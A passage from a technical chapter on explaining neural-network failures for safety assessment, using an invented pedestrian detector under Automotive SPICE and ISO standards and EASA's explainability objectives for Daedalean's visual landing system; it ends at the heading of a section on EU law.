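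## A pedestrian detector: explaining failures under automotive standards

In radiology, explanations worked best for people looking for faults across many images, which is also what engineers developing pedestrian detectors do. A driver has no time to study a heat map before an emergency stop, so engineers do the explanation work in the months before release, and again when cars on the road fail to detect a pedestrian.

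In this section's invented example, a network detects pedestrians in a car's front-camera images so that the car can brake automatically. The test set contains 12,000 labelled pedestrians, and the network misses 600 (5%). The engineers need to find out what the missed pedestrians have in common and whether the pattern is a hazard.

### Clustering the failures

Engineers usually look through failing images by hand, which is slow and makes it easy to overlook a pattern. Hazem Fahmy, Mohammed Attaoui, Fabrizio Pastore and Lionel Briand, with various co-authors, have developed methods that sort the images into groups first. HUDD (2021) groups them by what happened inside the network:

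1. Run the test set and collect every image on which the network was wrong.
2. For each image, make a heat map of the network's internal neurons. HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it.
3. Calculate the distance between every two heat maps.
4. Merge the closest images into a group, then the closest groups, and stop when further merging would combine clearly different heat maps.
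5. Look at a few images from each group, or cluster, and work out what they share.
6. Gather new unlabelled images, pick the ones closest to the clusters, label those and retrain the network with them.

The distance between the heat maps of images *a* and *b* is:

```
d(a, b) = √( Σ over i, j of (H_a(i, j) − H_b(i, j))² )
```

*H(i, j)* is the relevance of the neuron in row *i* and column *j*. Step 6 saves a good deal of money because a carmaker can record street scenes cheaply but has to pay people to label them.

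HUDD is hard to apply to a missed pedestrian because there is no detection to explain. The engineers would have to start from the network's "pedestrian" score at the pedestrian's labelled location.

SAFE (2022) extracts features from the failing images using a different network, already trained on everyday photographs, so it does not need access to the detector's internals. It then clusters the images by these features with the DBSCAN algorithm. DBSCAN starts a cluster from an image that has enough neighbours within a set distance, adds those neighbours, and keeps expanding from any of them that also have enough neighbours. It leaves isolated images out of every cluster, and a safety engineer still has to look at them.

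In 2023 the four researchers compared 99 combinations of methods for describing images, compressing the descriptions and clustering them, using failures with known causes. The best combination described the images with a pretrained network, as SAFE does, and clustered them with DBSCAN. Almost all the images in each of its clusters had the same cause of failure, even when that cause accounted for only a small share of the failures. This combination grouped the failures better than the methods based on neuron heat maps, although it used no information from inside the failing network. However, its clusters describe the failing images and give no direct evidence of what the network relied on.

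SEDE, another of the group's methods, uses a simulator to produce images that resemble the real failures. It then derives a readable rule from the simulator's settings, such as "sun below 5° and clothing brightness below 0.2" for a pedestrian detector. Retraining with images generated from such rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

Many of the networks in these studies processed images of the driver, for example to estimate head pose or gaze direction, so a face filled much of the image. A pedestrian 60 metres away may fill less than 1% of a street scene. Clustering whole images would then group the failures by street, so the engineers should crop the area around each missed person before clustering.

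### From a cluster to a hazard

Suppose clustering sorts the missed pedestrians into the three groups below, leaving 160 who fit none of them. The engineers then count how many pedestrians of each kind are in the whole test set.

| Cluster | Missed | In the test set | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by parked cars | 210 | 1,400 | 15% |
| Dark clothing at dusk | 140 | 700 | 20% |
| On a zebra crossing | 90 | 2,250 | 4% |

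The network misses people at zebra crossings slightly less often than elsewhere, even though its failures there form a cluster. Those images were grouped together because white stripes look alike. Clustering uses only failures, so it can't show whether the network handles similar cases well. To find out, the engineers have to label at least a sample of the successes.

The detector's miss rate is highest for pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, but the cause could be the clothing, the light or both. The engineers can test this in a simulator by giving the same 140 people pale coats and changing nothing else. If the network now detects 115 of them, the clothing is at least part of the cause.

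Whether the misses are dangerous depends on the rest of the car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres a second. If the network processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in one frame, the car travels 1.4 metres before the next frame. If it misses the same person for two seconds, the car travels 28 metres. For the hazard analysis, the engineers therefore need to check how long the misses last and whether the radar detected the same people.

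A working group on testing suggested judging an explanation by what the tester achieves with it, such as removing a bug (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*). That is a good standard for clusters. After retraining, the engineers should measure the miss rate on new images of people in dark clothing at dusk and check that the network has not become worse at detecting anyone else.

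### Concepts inside the detector

The simulator test depends on how realistic the simulated coats are. Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, offer a way to test for "dark clothing" inside the network itself:

1. Collect, say, 100 pictures of people in dark clothing and 100 random pictures of other people.
2. Run all of them through the detector and record the activations, meaning the outputs of the neurons, at one layer.
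3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the dark-clothing side.
4. For each pedestrian in a test set, calculate how the detector's score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of *v*.

```
S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v
TCAV score = share of images x for which S(x) > 0
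```

Here *a(x)* is the layer's activations for image *x*, and *h* is the part of the network from that layer to the "pedestrian" score. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, the gradient for one pedestrian is (0.5, −0.9), and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *S* is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.42, so making the activations more like those for dark clothing would lower the score. If *S* is positive for only 40 of 500 pedestrians, the TCAV score is 0.08, and dark clothing lowers the "pedestrian" score for almost all of them.

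A linear classifier will find some direction even between two sets of random pictures. Kim's team therefore repeats the procedure with many random sets and discards a concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. This check does not catch a badly chosen set of examples. If most of the dark-clothing pictures come from night drives, *v* may stand for "night", so the random pictures should have similar lighting. The TCAV score also ignores the size of each value, so −0.0001 counts as much as −0.42.

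Somebody has to think of a concept before testing it. Clusters are one source of ideas. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the detector's activations from a long list of features while using only a few of them for each image:

```
f = ReLU(W·a + b)
â = V·f + c
loss = |a − â|² + λ × Σ |f(k)|
```

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training determines the weights *W* and *V* and the offsets *b* and *c*. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations *â*, and the second penalises using many features at once. A layer with 1,000 neurons might yield 16,000 features, of which 30 are active for a typical image. Engineers name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

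Researchers developed this technique mainly for language models, but in 2025 Pach and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The features corresponded to single recognisable things more often than CLIP's own neurons did. Changing features inside CLIP's image encoder also changed what a chatbot using that encoder wrote about a picture. Stevens and colleagues (2025) also found features in vision models and altered them to test their effects.

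Engineers might find a feature in the pedestrian detector that responds to reflective strips, even if they had not suspected beforehand that the strips mattered. If the detector stops finding road workers when the engineers switch the feature off, it probably relies on the strips. The engineers can check this with pictures of workers without vests.

For now, a sparse autoencoder is more useful for deciding what to test than as evidence for an assessor. Fel and colleagues showed in 2025 that autoencoders trained on similar data can learn very different features, so an assessor who trained a new one might not find the reflective-strip feature. The team should keep the original autoencoder with its explanation records and rely on the photographs of workers without vests as evidence.

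### Automotive SPICE

Carmakers use Automotive SPICE to assess how well their suppliers develop software. The quality management centre of the German carmakers' association (VDA QMC) publishes it and released version 4.0 on 29 November 2023, according to its *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2023). That version added four processes for machine learning engineering (MLE) and a supporting process for data (SUP.11). The table follows UL's *Automotive SPICE® Pocket Guide*, except for the examples in the last column, which are invented.

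| Process | What the project does | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| MLE.1 Requirements analysis | Derives requirements for the model and its data from the software requirements | Detect at least 95% of pedestrians in the test set |
| MLE.2 Architecture | Designs the model and the steps before and after it, and analyses the design | Number of layers, image size, rule for merging overlapping detections |
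| MLE.3 Training | Selects data, then trains and tunes the model | Training stops when the miss rate on validation images stops falling |
| MLE.4 Model testing | Tests the trained model, and the version that will run in the car, on data kept out of training | Miss rates by light, weather and distance |
| SUP.11 Data management | Collects, labels and checks data, and acts to avoid bias | Two people label the same images to see whether they agree |

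Each process consists of "base practices", such as creating a test data set, with notes that offer optional advice. In the machine learning processes, explainability appears only in a note to MLE.2, which suggests that it "might be" a criterion for analysing the architecture. A note to MLE.4 comes closer to failure clustering, suggesting that an evaluation of the test logs might include "pattern analysis of failed test data". A project can ignore both notes and still carry out every base practice.

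Version 4.1 has since replaced 4.0, according to VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guideline Edition_2026* (2026). In a May talk, *Automotive SPICE 4.1*, Harman (2026) called it a minor update, and its main change to machine learning was dropping a practice on resource consumption. Explainability is still only an example in a note in the April preview, VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026). In *Critical Analysis of ASPICE® 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements*, Lami and Falcini (2026) describe the 4.0 processes as a "first baseline", so later versions may go further.

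A carmaker can bring explanations into the assessment by making them a requirement under MLE.1. For example, it could require the team to assign at least 70% of missed pedestrians to named groups before each release and to confirm each group's cause with altered images. Under MLE.4, the supplier must then test against this requirement like any other.

### How assessors arrive at a rating

VDA QMC recognises two sources of evidence: work products, such as plans, data sets and test results, and statements by the people who do or manage the work. For MLE.4, an assessor might ask a test engineer how the team chose its test scenarios, then check the answer against the test plan and results. VDA QMC warns that a link between a requirement and a test does not make the two consistent, so assessors also need to read the work products carefully.

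The assessor then judges how far the process achieves each of several attributes:

| Rating | Achievement |
|---|---|
| Not achieved | Up to 15% |
| Partially achieved | Over 15%, up to 50% |
| Largely achieved | Over 50%, up to 85% |
| Fully achieved | Over 85% |

These ratings determine a capability level from 0 to 5. A process reaches level 1 if it largely or fully achieves its purpose. For level 2, it must fully achieve its purpose, and the project must largely or fully achieve two further attributes covering planning the work and controlling its products.

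Assessors assign the percentages by judgement, and their judgements differ. Heimgärtner (2025), an experienced assessor, reports in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for Automotive Systems* having repeatedly seen subjective differences in manual assessments. The paper gives a single test report as an example of weak evidence for comprehensive testing, and several reports linked to requirements as an example of strong evidence.

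The pedestrian detector could earn "fully achieved" for all five processes. It meets its requirement by detecting exactly 95% of the pedestrians in the test set. The supplier selected the data as planned, tested both versions of the model, linked every result to a requirement and reported the results to the carmaker. The detector would still miss one in five people in dark clothing at dusk, because no requirement covered them. A good assessor might ask why, but the rating would apply only to the supplier's work on the existing requirements.

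A rating above 85% describes a supplier's processes, though it is also easy to mistake for a measure of detection. The glossary of VDA's *Automotive SPICE® Guidelines* (2026) defines process capability as the ability of a process "to meet current or projected business goals". A supplier with excellent processes can still build a poor detector if the task is too hard for its cameras. Some assessments leave out machine learning because UL places the machine learning processes in the "flex scope", outside the basic set. A carmaker that receives a certificate or a summary should check which processes the assessor covered.

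### What goes into the safety argument

UL also lists which parts of the functional safety standard ISO 26262 each process supports, but leaves the entry for machine learning blank. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the system performs too poorly even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera-based neural network fails to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat.

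ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It requires an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI system, with evidence for each claim. The developer has to derive safety requirements for the system, show that the data suit them, test the system, analyse the causes of its errors and plan how to monitor it in use. The document treats explainability as one property that can matter to safety but does not prescribe a method.

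For the detector, the argument might include the claim that a person in dark clothing at dusk faces no unreasonable risk. The cluster shows why this claim is necessary. The evidence for it would be the retrained network's miss rate on new images and tests in which the radar triggered the brake when the camera missed somebody. A heat map of a correct detection would add very little to that evidence.

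In the United States, Ford, General Motors and Stellantis drew up a proposal through their joint research body, USCAR. In *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023), they list what a supplier should hand over with a neural network. The list includes:

- the conditions in which the component should work, with negative examples such as banners that show pictures of people
- the origin of the data, how much of it the supplier discarded, and its distribution by place, weather and time of day
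- the architecture, training settings and results during training
- test results for the model, for the code that runs in the car, and for the complete driving feature

DL-SPICE is inspired by Automotive SPICE but gives the carmaker much more evidence about the product. The carmaker may also supply its own test data with expected answers, which makes it harder for a supplier to choose favorable images. Separate results for the code in the car matter because engineers usually compress a network to fit the car's computer. Compression can change which pedestrians the network misses, so clusters from the original network may be out of date.

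Li and colleagues name the lack of interpretability as one of the problems with AI components, yet they don't ask for explanations in any of their 11 sections. They come nearest in the last section, where they suggest a report on failures after release, with their severity and "causal factors" such as weather or lighting. A supplier would have to explain the failures to complete this report, but DL-SPICE doesn't specify a method. Listing the conditions present at each failure would be a poor substitute for an explanation, as the zebra crossings show.

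The German project veoPipe does make explainability part of the documentation. Brajovic and Huber, of the research institute Fraunhofer IPA, describe four reporting cards, which cover the use case and its risks, the data, model development, and operation. The model development card includes explainability alongside training and testing, and the cards refer developers to relevant standards, tools and papers. The project tried the cards on automotive applications, including pedestrian tracking.

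In the project's interviews, industry partners said they had experimented with explanation methods and found them too unreliable for practical use. At best, the methods helped find errors in a model, but they did not help show that an application was safe. Certification bodies said they could hardly set specific requirements in such a fast-moving field. They thought the best a company could do was show that it had recognised the problem, for example by applying LIME or SHAP.

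That test is weak because a supplier could pass it by running SHAP on ten images and filing the results. An assessor would learn more by asking which fault the explanations uncovered and what the miss rate was before and after the repair.

### Does a safety assessment need explanations?

In "Explainability First!", a contribution to the volume by Greenyer and colleagues, software engineering researcher Markus Borg argues that engineers can't trace safety requirements to a trained network or predict when the network will fail. Borg concludes that nobody can certify such a system before finding ways to explain why it is safe.

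Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, quantify part of this problem by assessing the software methods in ISO 26262, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. If people have a specification for a model but cannot interpret the model, only 26% of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs, still apply, compared with 97% of the testing methods.

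The second figure assumes a specification, and nobody has a complete one for "pedestrian", so it supports the opposing view, that thorough testing and monitoring are enough, less than it seems to. Without a specification, only 52% of the testing methods apply, even to an interpretable model. A pedestrian detector lacks both a complete specification and interpretability, so its position is worse than either figure suggests. Salay and Czarnecki add that interpretability would be useful even without a specification, because anybody can recognise bad logic in a method for spotting pedestrians.

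Testing is also limited by which cases the engineers collect. To be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 people of some kind, they need to test it on about 3,000 such people without a miss. People in dark clothing at dusk make up about 6% of the test set, so a random collection would need some 51,000 labelled pedestrians to include 3,000 of them. Once clustering has identified this group, the engineers can film more people in dark clothing at dusk.

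Monitoring has a similar gap. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the car's log looks the same as it would on an empty road. Only the radar, the driver or a collision can reveal the miss.

These are good arguments for explaining failures, but they do not show that an assessor needs a reason for every detection. Later, in 2023, Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case that did not depend on explaining individual outputs. It covered the machine learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and relied mainly on detailed data requirements, tests, and a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. SMIRK ran only in a simulator and under very restricted conditions, so it is a modest precedent.

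Borg was therefore right that a safety case has to explain why the system is safe, and test results can provide much of that explanation. An assessor should reject a detector whose developers can't say which people it tends to miss, even if its average performance is excellent. If they can, and if tests on new images show that the remaining misses are rare enough, the assessor shouldn't reject the detector just because it lacks heat maps.

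## A landing guidance system: EASA's explainability objectives

Automotive SPICE mentions explainability only in a note, which a supplier can ignore, but EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, has written 19 numbered objectives for it. They appear in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (2024), which gives guidance to applicants (firms seeking approval for aviation systems that contain machine learning). In Annex 2, EASA applies some of the objectives to real products, including a system that guides pilots to a runway.

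### What the landing system does

The Swiss company Daedalean developed the Visual Landing System for landing general aviation aircraft, most of them small and privately owned, in daylight and clear weather. Its only external sensor is a forward-facing camera. The system finds runways in the camera image, and the pilot selects one. During the final descent, a display shows how far the aircraft is left or right of the correct path and how far above or below it.

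The neural network only locates the runway and its four corners in a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels. Ordinary software then uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the corners. Suppose a runway is 1,500 metres long and its near edge is 2,000 metres ahead. From a height of 105 metres, the near edge appears 3.0° below the horizon and the far edge 1.7°, a gap of 1.3°. From 140 metres, the gap is 1.7°. The runway looks taller from higher up, so the software can calculate the aircraft's height without machine learning.

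The cockpit display includes a zoomed-in picture of the runway with the corners the network found. EASA considers this a powerful explanation of the quality of the guidance, because accurate corners lead to accurate guidance. The explanation is faithful by design for the step from corners to guidance, since the software calculates the guidance from those corners. The picture doesn't show why the network put the corners there, which a developer needs to know, though a pilot can manage without it. If the network had learned to find the near edge from a white hangar beside the runway, the corners would look right until the aircraft reached an airport without one.

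Annex 2 has entries for five of the 19 objectives. Developers used heat maps to check whether the network relied on markings peculiar to one runway or on nearby objects, a check that would reveal any reliance on the hangar. The other four entries cover data recording, the corner picture, the validity of explanations and warnings about unsafe conditions. Annex 2 has no entry on who needed the heat maps or why. This omission is excusable because EASA never meant its examples to be complete, but Annex 2 also concludes that the system can fully cover every objective and needs no extra protection. An applicant who copied the example would have too little evidence for that conclusion.

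### Why learning assurance comes first

EASA holds that explainability is "impractical" without learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in how a network learns so that it meets its requirements, performs well on new data and keeps working in adverse conditions. The applicant specifies the operating conditions, collects data that represent them, trains and tests the network, and then tests it again on the computer that will run it in flight. The process ends with an independent check of the data and the learning.

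EASA also wants the applicant to put a number on how much worse the network could perform in service than in testing. One standard bound is:

```
true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )
```

Here *n* is the number of independent tests and *δ* is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 images and *δ* = 0.01, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. But successive images of one landing are nearly identical, so they are not independent tests. If the 10,000 images came from 50 landings, the safe choice for *n* is 50, and the margin grows to 21 points. The bound also fails if the test landings differ from those in service. Daedalean therefore kept some runways out of the training data and used them for testing.

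EASA has good reason to put this work first. Heat maps that highlight runway edges at ten airports are no guide to an eleventh unless someone has established that the network's performance carries over to new airports.

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues at EASA and Daedalean (2024) treat learning assurance as itself an explanation of the whole system, stronger than any available for complex human decisions. This stretches the word "explanation" too far, because a statistical guarantee bounds how often the network will be wrong but doesn't show what it relies on. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, for example, would have passed a statistical test at the hospitals where it was trained.

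However, Cima and colleagues recognise that the guarantee depends on the developers identifying the operating conditions correctly, and they recommend using explanations to check this. Their example is the often-repeated story of a tank detector that had learned to recognise the time of day. Learning assurance and explanation therefore depend on each other, and a team has to alternate between them. An assessor can still enforce EASA's order in one respect, by refusing to accept heat maps in place of test results.

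### Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09

The first nine objectives serve engineers, certification staff and safety investigators.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Landing system in Annex 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone except end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise | No entry |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of them needs | No entry |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs | Heat maps |
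| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate its confidence in its output | No entry, but the system estimates its uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | Have it monitor whether inputs stay within the specified conditions | No entry, but unfamiliar images switch the guidance off |
| EXP-06 | Have it monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | No entry |
| EXP-07 | Have it monitor whether confidence stays high enough | No entry, but high uncertainty switches the guidance off |
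| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring | No entry |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve them | Real-time recording of inputs and outputs |

EXP-01 and EXP-02 provide the basis for explanation requirements. EASA expects the explainability needs to include at least a stronger link between inputs and outputs, the detection of remaining bias, and the absence of unintended behaviour. For the landing system, a certification engineer might need to know whether the predicted corners depend on anything outside the runway. A team can test that by removing hangars, roads and parked aircraft from 500 images and measuring how far the predicted corners move.

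Assessors should watch for a gap in EXP-03. Taken literally, it requires the applicant to document the methods, but not the findings or the team's response to them. A file that describes heat maps in detail but contains no findings could appear to satisfy it.

EXP-04 to EXP-08 are mostly monitoring duties. For EXP-05, the applicant needs a list of operating conditions, which for the landing system includes altitude, distance to the runway, weather, time of day, brightness and contrast. EASA wants the system to check both the range and the distribution of its inputs. A range check is simple, but it can accept a picture of a motorway if the brightness and contrast are within limits. Detecting that error takes a distribution check, which tests whether the whole image resembles those the system was developed for. Cima and colleagues point out that this is hard for an image with 786,432 separate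 values, and that the check yields statistical evidence rather than a definite yes or no.

The landing system's confidence estimates need a separate test. The system estimates uncertainty from two sources, noise in the image (such as haze) and gaps in what the network has learned. Suppose that in each of 1,000 independent landings it reports a 95% chance that a corner lies within two pixels of the position it gives. About 950 of those corners should lie that close. If only 800 do, the system is overconfident, and a monitor that relies on its confidence will switch the guidance off too rarely.

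None of this monitoring explains why the system produced an output. It may still help a pilot more than a heat map would, as the chest X-ray results suggest, because confidence was a better guide to errors there. But an applicant could satisfy six of the nine objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-09, without explaining any runway detections, so an assessor should count those six separately from the explanation work.

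### Item-level and output-level explanations

EASA distinguishes explanations of the "item", meaning the trained network as a whole, from explanations of one output. These correspond to global and local explanations. Its suggested methods for single outputs include heat maps and local approximation, the approach behind LIME. For the whole network, one suggestion is to look for maximally activating inputs, the images to which some part of the network responds most strongly:

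1. Choose a quantity *g* inside the network, such as the average output of a group of neurons.
2. Run a set of images *D* through the network and record *g* for each.
3. Keep the images with the highest values, for example the top nine.
4. Look for what they have in common.

```
x* = the image x in D with the largest g(x)
```

Cima and colleagues did this with a network trained to detect other aircraft. For the landing network, suppose the top nine images for one group of neurons all show the white stripes painted at the start of a runway. This is weak evidence that the group detects stripes if 80% of all the images show them, because nine images picked at random would then all show stripes 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The nine might also be successive frames of one landing. Engineers would get better evidence by taking at most one image per landing, comparing the result with a random selection,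 and then erasing the stripes to see whether *g* falls and the corners move.

Even then, the method finds only what is already in the images. In a demonstration, the aircraft detector identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training pictures showed a helicopter whose rotor stands on a roughly cone-shaped part. A search through pictures of aircraft would probably return helicopters and raise no suspicion.

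A generative method can go beyond the images by creating an input from random noise and adjusting it step by step to maximise:

```
g(x) − R(x)
```

*R* is a penalty for images that look unnatural. The result might be a bare triangle, which would reveal the problem. But different settings produce quite different pictures, and Cima and colleagues warn that researchers usually publish the ones that are easiest to interpret. They regard both methods as sanity checks that may expose a fault but can't show that a network works correctly. They add that testing should already have caught any errors that maximally activating inputs reveal.

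For these reasons, Cima and colleagues want developers to set requirements before choosing a method. A team that applies methods blindly may become more confident without better grounds for it. The order of EXP-01 to EXP-03 reflects this requirements-first approach, which makes it more awkward that the landing example starts at EXP-03.

### Recording data for investigators

EXP-09 covers three uses of recorded data. Airlines and other operators use it to monitor whether they are operating the system safely. The applicant uses it to look for signs that the system is drifting from its expected behaviour, such as a change in the kinds of images the system receives. Accident investigators use it to reconstruct what happened.

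Investigators have the most demanding needs. EASA expects the data to show the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs, any unexpected behaviour, and any breakdown in how the system and the pilot worked together. For an airborne system, the data must be stored in crashworthy memory that keeps them for long periods without power. Investigators also need help finding the memory after a crash, and tools to make its contents readable. Recording starts no later than the system does.

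As with the retired wheel network, investigators can produce new explanations only if they have both the image and the exact network. EXP-09 doesn't explicitly require keeping the network, but EASA's separate configuration management objective requires the applicant to archive versions and keep them retrievable.

The landing example undermines this by allowing the system, when storage is limited, to record only outputs, or only situations where it disagrees with other sensors or is highly uncertain. Under the second option, there might be no record at all if the network was wrong but reported low uncertainty and no other sensor was available for comparison. The storage saved is also small, since at ten images a second the network's inputs for a five-minute approach take up about 2.4 gigabytes before compression. An assessor should ask for all of these inputs, plus some original camera pictures,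 because a fault may lie in the software that crops the image before the network receives it.

### Explanations for pilots

EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for explanations to end users, who include pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. It proposes five attributes for judging these explanations, and objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 give the applicant tasks based on those attributes. The evidence in the last column is a suggestion for the landing system, not part of the guidance.

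| Attribute | What EASA expects | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The explanation is clear and unambiguous | Pilots look at the corner picture for two seconds and state what it means; the team counts mistakes |
| Relevance | The user can judge from it whether the decision or action is appropriate | Pilots fly simulated approaches, some with wrong corners; the team counts how many bad approaches they abandon with and without the picture |
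| Level of abstraction | The amount of detail suits the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust | Workload and reaction times with a simple and a detailed display |
| Timeliness | The explanation arrives when the user needs it, and more is available on request | Time from a fault to the warning, and from the warning to the pilot's response |
| Validity | The explanation is valid | Engineers recalculate the guidance from the displayed corners and compare it with what the pilot saw |

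Timeliness covers when an explanation is given as well as how quickly. If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants it to inform the crew first, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may have to wait until afterwards. Some explanation is also given in training, before the flight, and a pilot who has learned how the system works can often interpret its behaviour unaided.

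EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations, while those who don't may want more detail. Following this advice is risky because a designer would give the least information to the pilots least likely to check the system's landing guidance. Time pressure and expertise are better reasons to shorten an explanation.

Of the five attributes, validity comes closest to faithfulness, but EXP-17 is a single sentence with no suggested way to comply, whereas EASA discusses the other four at length. The landing example addresses EXP-17 with the system's uncertainty estimates, which rate how accurate the corners are, not whether the picture shows the corners that produced the guidance. The team could check that with the recalculation in the table, allowing some tolerance because the software smooths the aircraft's position over several images. They can also shift one corner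 by ten pixels on a test bench and check that the picture and the guidance both change.

EXP-18 and EXP-19 deal with the results of monitoring. Pilots need procedures for when the system detects unsuitable conditions or its confidence drops, and they need the warning early enough to act. The landing system withdraws its guidance in these cases, which is safer than showing bad guidance. But a pilot close to the ground must notice the loss and know whether to continue by eye or climb away.

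How much of this an applicant has to do depends on the system's authority. EASA places systems that only provide information at Level 1A and those that help people make a decision or choose an action at Level 1B. Level 2 systems can act under a person's full oversight, and Level 3 systems make and carry out decisions on their own authority. EASA considers existing cockpit design rules sufficient for Level 1A, so special explanations for pilots are necessary only from Level 1B.

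Annex 2 places the landing system at Level 1A because the system does not suggest actions. But the functions it lists include signalling when a pilot should abort a landing, which looks very much like a suggestion. The signal may come from ordinary monitoring software rather than the network, but the pilot would want to know the reason for it either way. An assessor should settle the system's level before accepting that the pilot needs no explanation.

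### What to repeat after a change

An approved network rarely stays in the setting it was approved for. EASA lists which objectives apply again after each of four kinds of change. In the table below, "reuse" means that the applicant can take credit for the earlier project's records.

| Objectives | New airport | New function | New development environment | New inference platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
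| EXP-01 and EXP-02: who needs what | Reuse | Repeat | Reuse | Reuse |
| EXP-03: explanation methods | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Reuse |
| EXP-04 to EXP-09: confidence, monitoring and recording | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

A new airport may have surroundings on which the network has never been tested, even if its weights are unchanged. A new function changes the needs themselves, as in EASA's example of a network that detects aircraft and now has to detect drones as well. After a change in the development environment, such as a later version of the training software, a network retrained on the same data can rely on different features.

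The inference platform is the computer that runs the finished network in the aircraft. Reusing the explanation work seems reasonable if the new computer gives the same results, but compressing the network to fit that computer may change the results, as in the car. EASA has a separate objective for verifying that such conversions have not harmed the network's defined properties. This covers what the network relies on only if the applicant has defined that as a property. An easy precaution is to run the 500 edited images from the earlier test on both computers and compare how far the corners move.

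EASA's table stops at EXP-09, so the applicant has to decide whether to repeat the trials with pilots. A new airport with a confusing layout might well justify repeating them, as would a smaller display.

The same question arises when an applicant starts from somebody else's network. EASA allows credit for the supplier's explanation documents, but if these are inadequate, the applicant must satisfy EXP-03 another way. If the applicant retrains the network for a new task, the old explanations need additions to cover what it has since learned. The UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends that early projects keep networks fixed once they are part of the system. This limits how often the applicant has to update the explanations.

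### How criticality changes the work

Aviation engineers assign each piece of airborne software an assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) down to D (minor). Depending on this level, EASA may expect the applicant to satisfy an objective, to satisfy it with independence (somebody other than the developer checks the work), or to decide whether to address it. EASA expects how much of EXP-01 to EXP-09 applies to depend mainly on criticality, because it considers explanations for developers and investigators necessary at every level of AI authority. A system that only displays information can still be critical if pilots act on it.

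EASA does not yet accept neural networks in the most critical software, levels A and B, because some of the methods needed to meet its hardest objectives at those levels don't exist. For now, it will accept networks trained on labelled examples only at levels C and D, and networks that learn without labels only at level D. Applicants also can't lower a network's level by surrounding it with other safeguards, as aviation rules sometimes permit for ordinary software.

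This is a problem for EASA's own example. Annex 2 says the landing system could contribute to failures as severe as "hazardous", the class just below catastrophic, which normally requires level B. A real applicant would probably have to restrict the system's use so that its worst failure would be less severe. More heat maps wouldn't help, because explanations don't reduce the harm a failure can do.

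If a later safety assessment moves a network from level D to level C, the applicant has to work out which extra objectives apply and whether the old records are good enough. EASA permits reverse engineering to fill gaps in those records. This can reconstruct a missing description of the network, but it can't recover images that nobody recorded.

### From guidance to rules

According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA published Issue 02 on 6 March 2024. Issue 02 is not law, but EASA can refer to it when setting conditions for a particular project. The first step towards binding requirements is Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA issued on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025).

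In the notice, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the specifications are meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works with them in a team. These two kinds of AI broadly match Levels 1 and 2 in Issue 02. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the proposal's main elements and reports that the proposal keeps the classification by authority, with safety impact as a further criterion. The consultation lasted three months.

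The biggest difference from Issue 02 is legal status. Applicants can now treat the 19 objectives as advance notice of possible conditions of approval. But the proposal is a general framework that must still be connected to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. EASA planned to do this in a second proposal in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

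EASA released proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* in June 2026, and consultation closed on 12 August 2026. EASA (2026) describes the proposal as extending the guidance to Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person at a distance or with nobody present. It also adds reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Under the scheme in Issue 02, a fully autonomous system has no end user and so needs no operational explanations. The only explanations still required are those for developers, certification staff and investigators, which makes a recording that lacks the inputs a much more serious defect.

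EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are jointly drafting a detailed process standard, which neither document provides. EUROCAE calls the draft ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. The FAA's concern about the draft's emphasis on process also applies to explanations, because an applicant can document every method under EXP-03 and still not know whether the network is relying on the runway or the hangar.

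## EU law: the technical file and the right to an explanation

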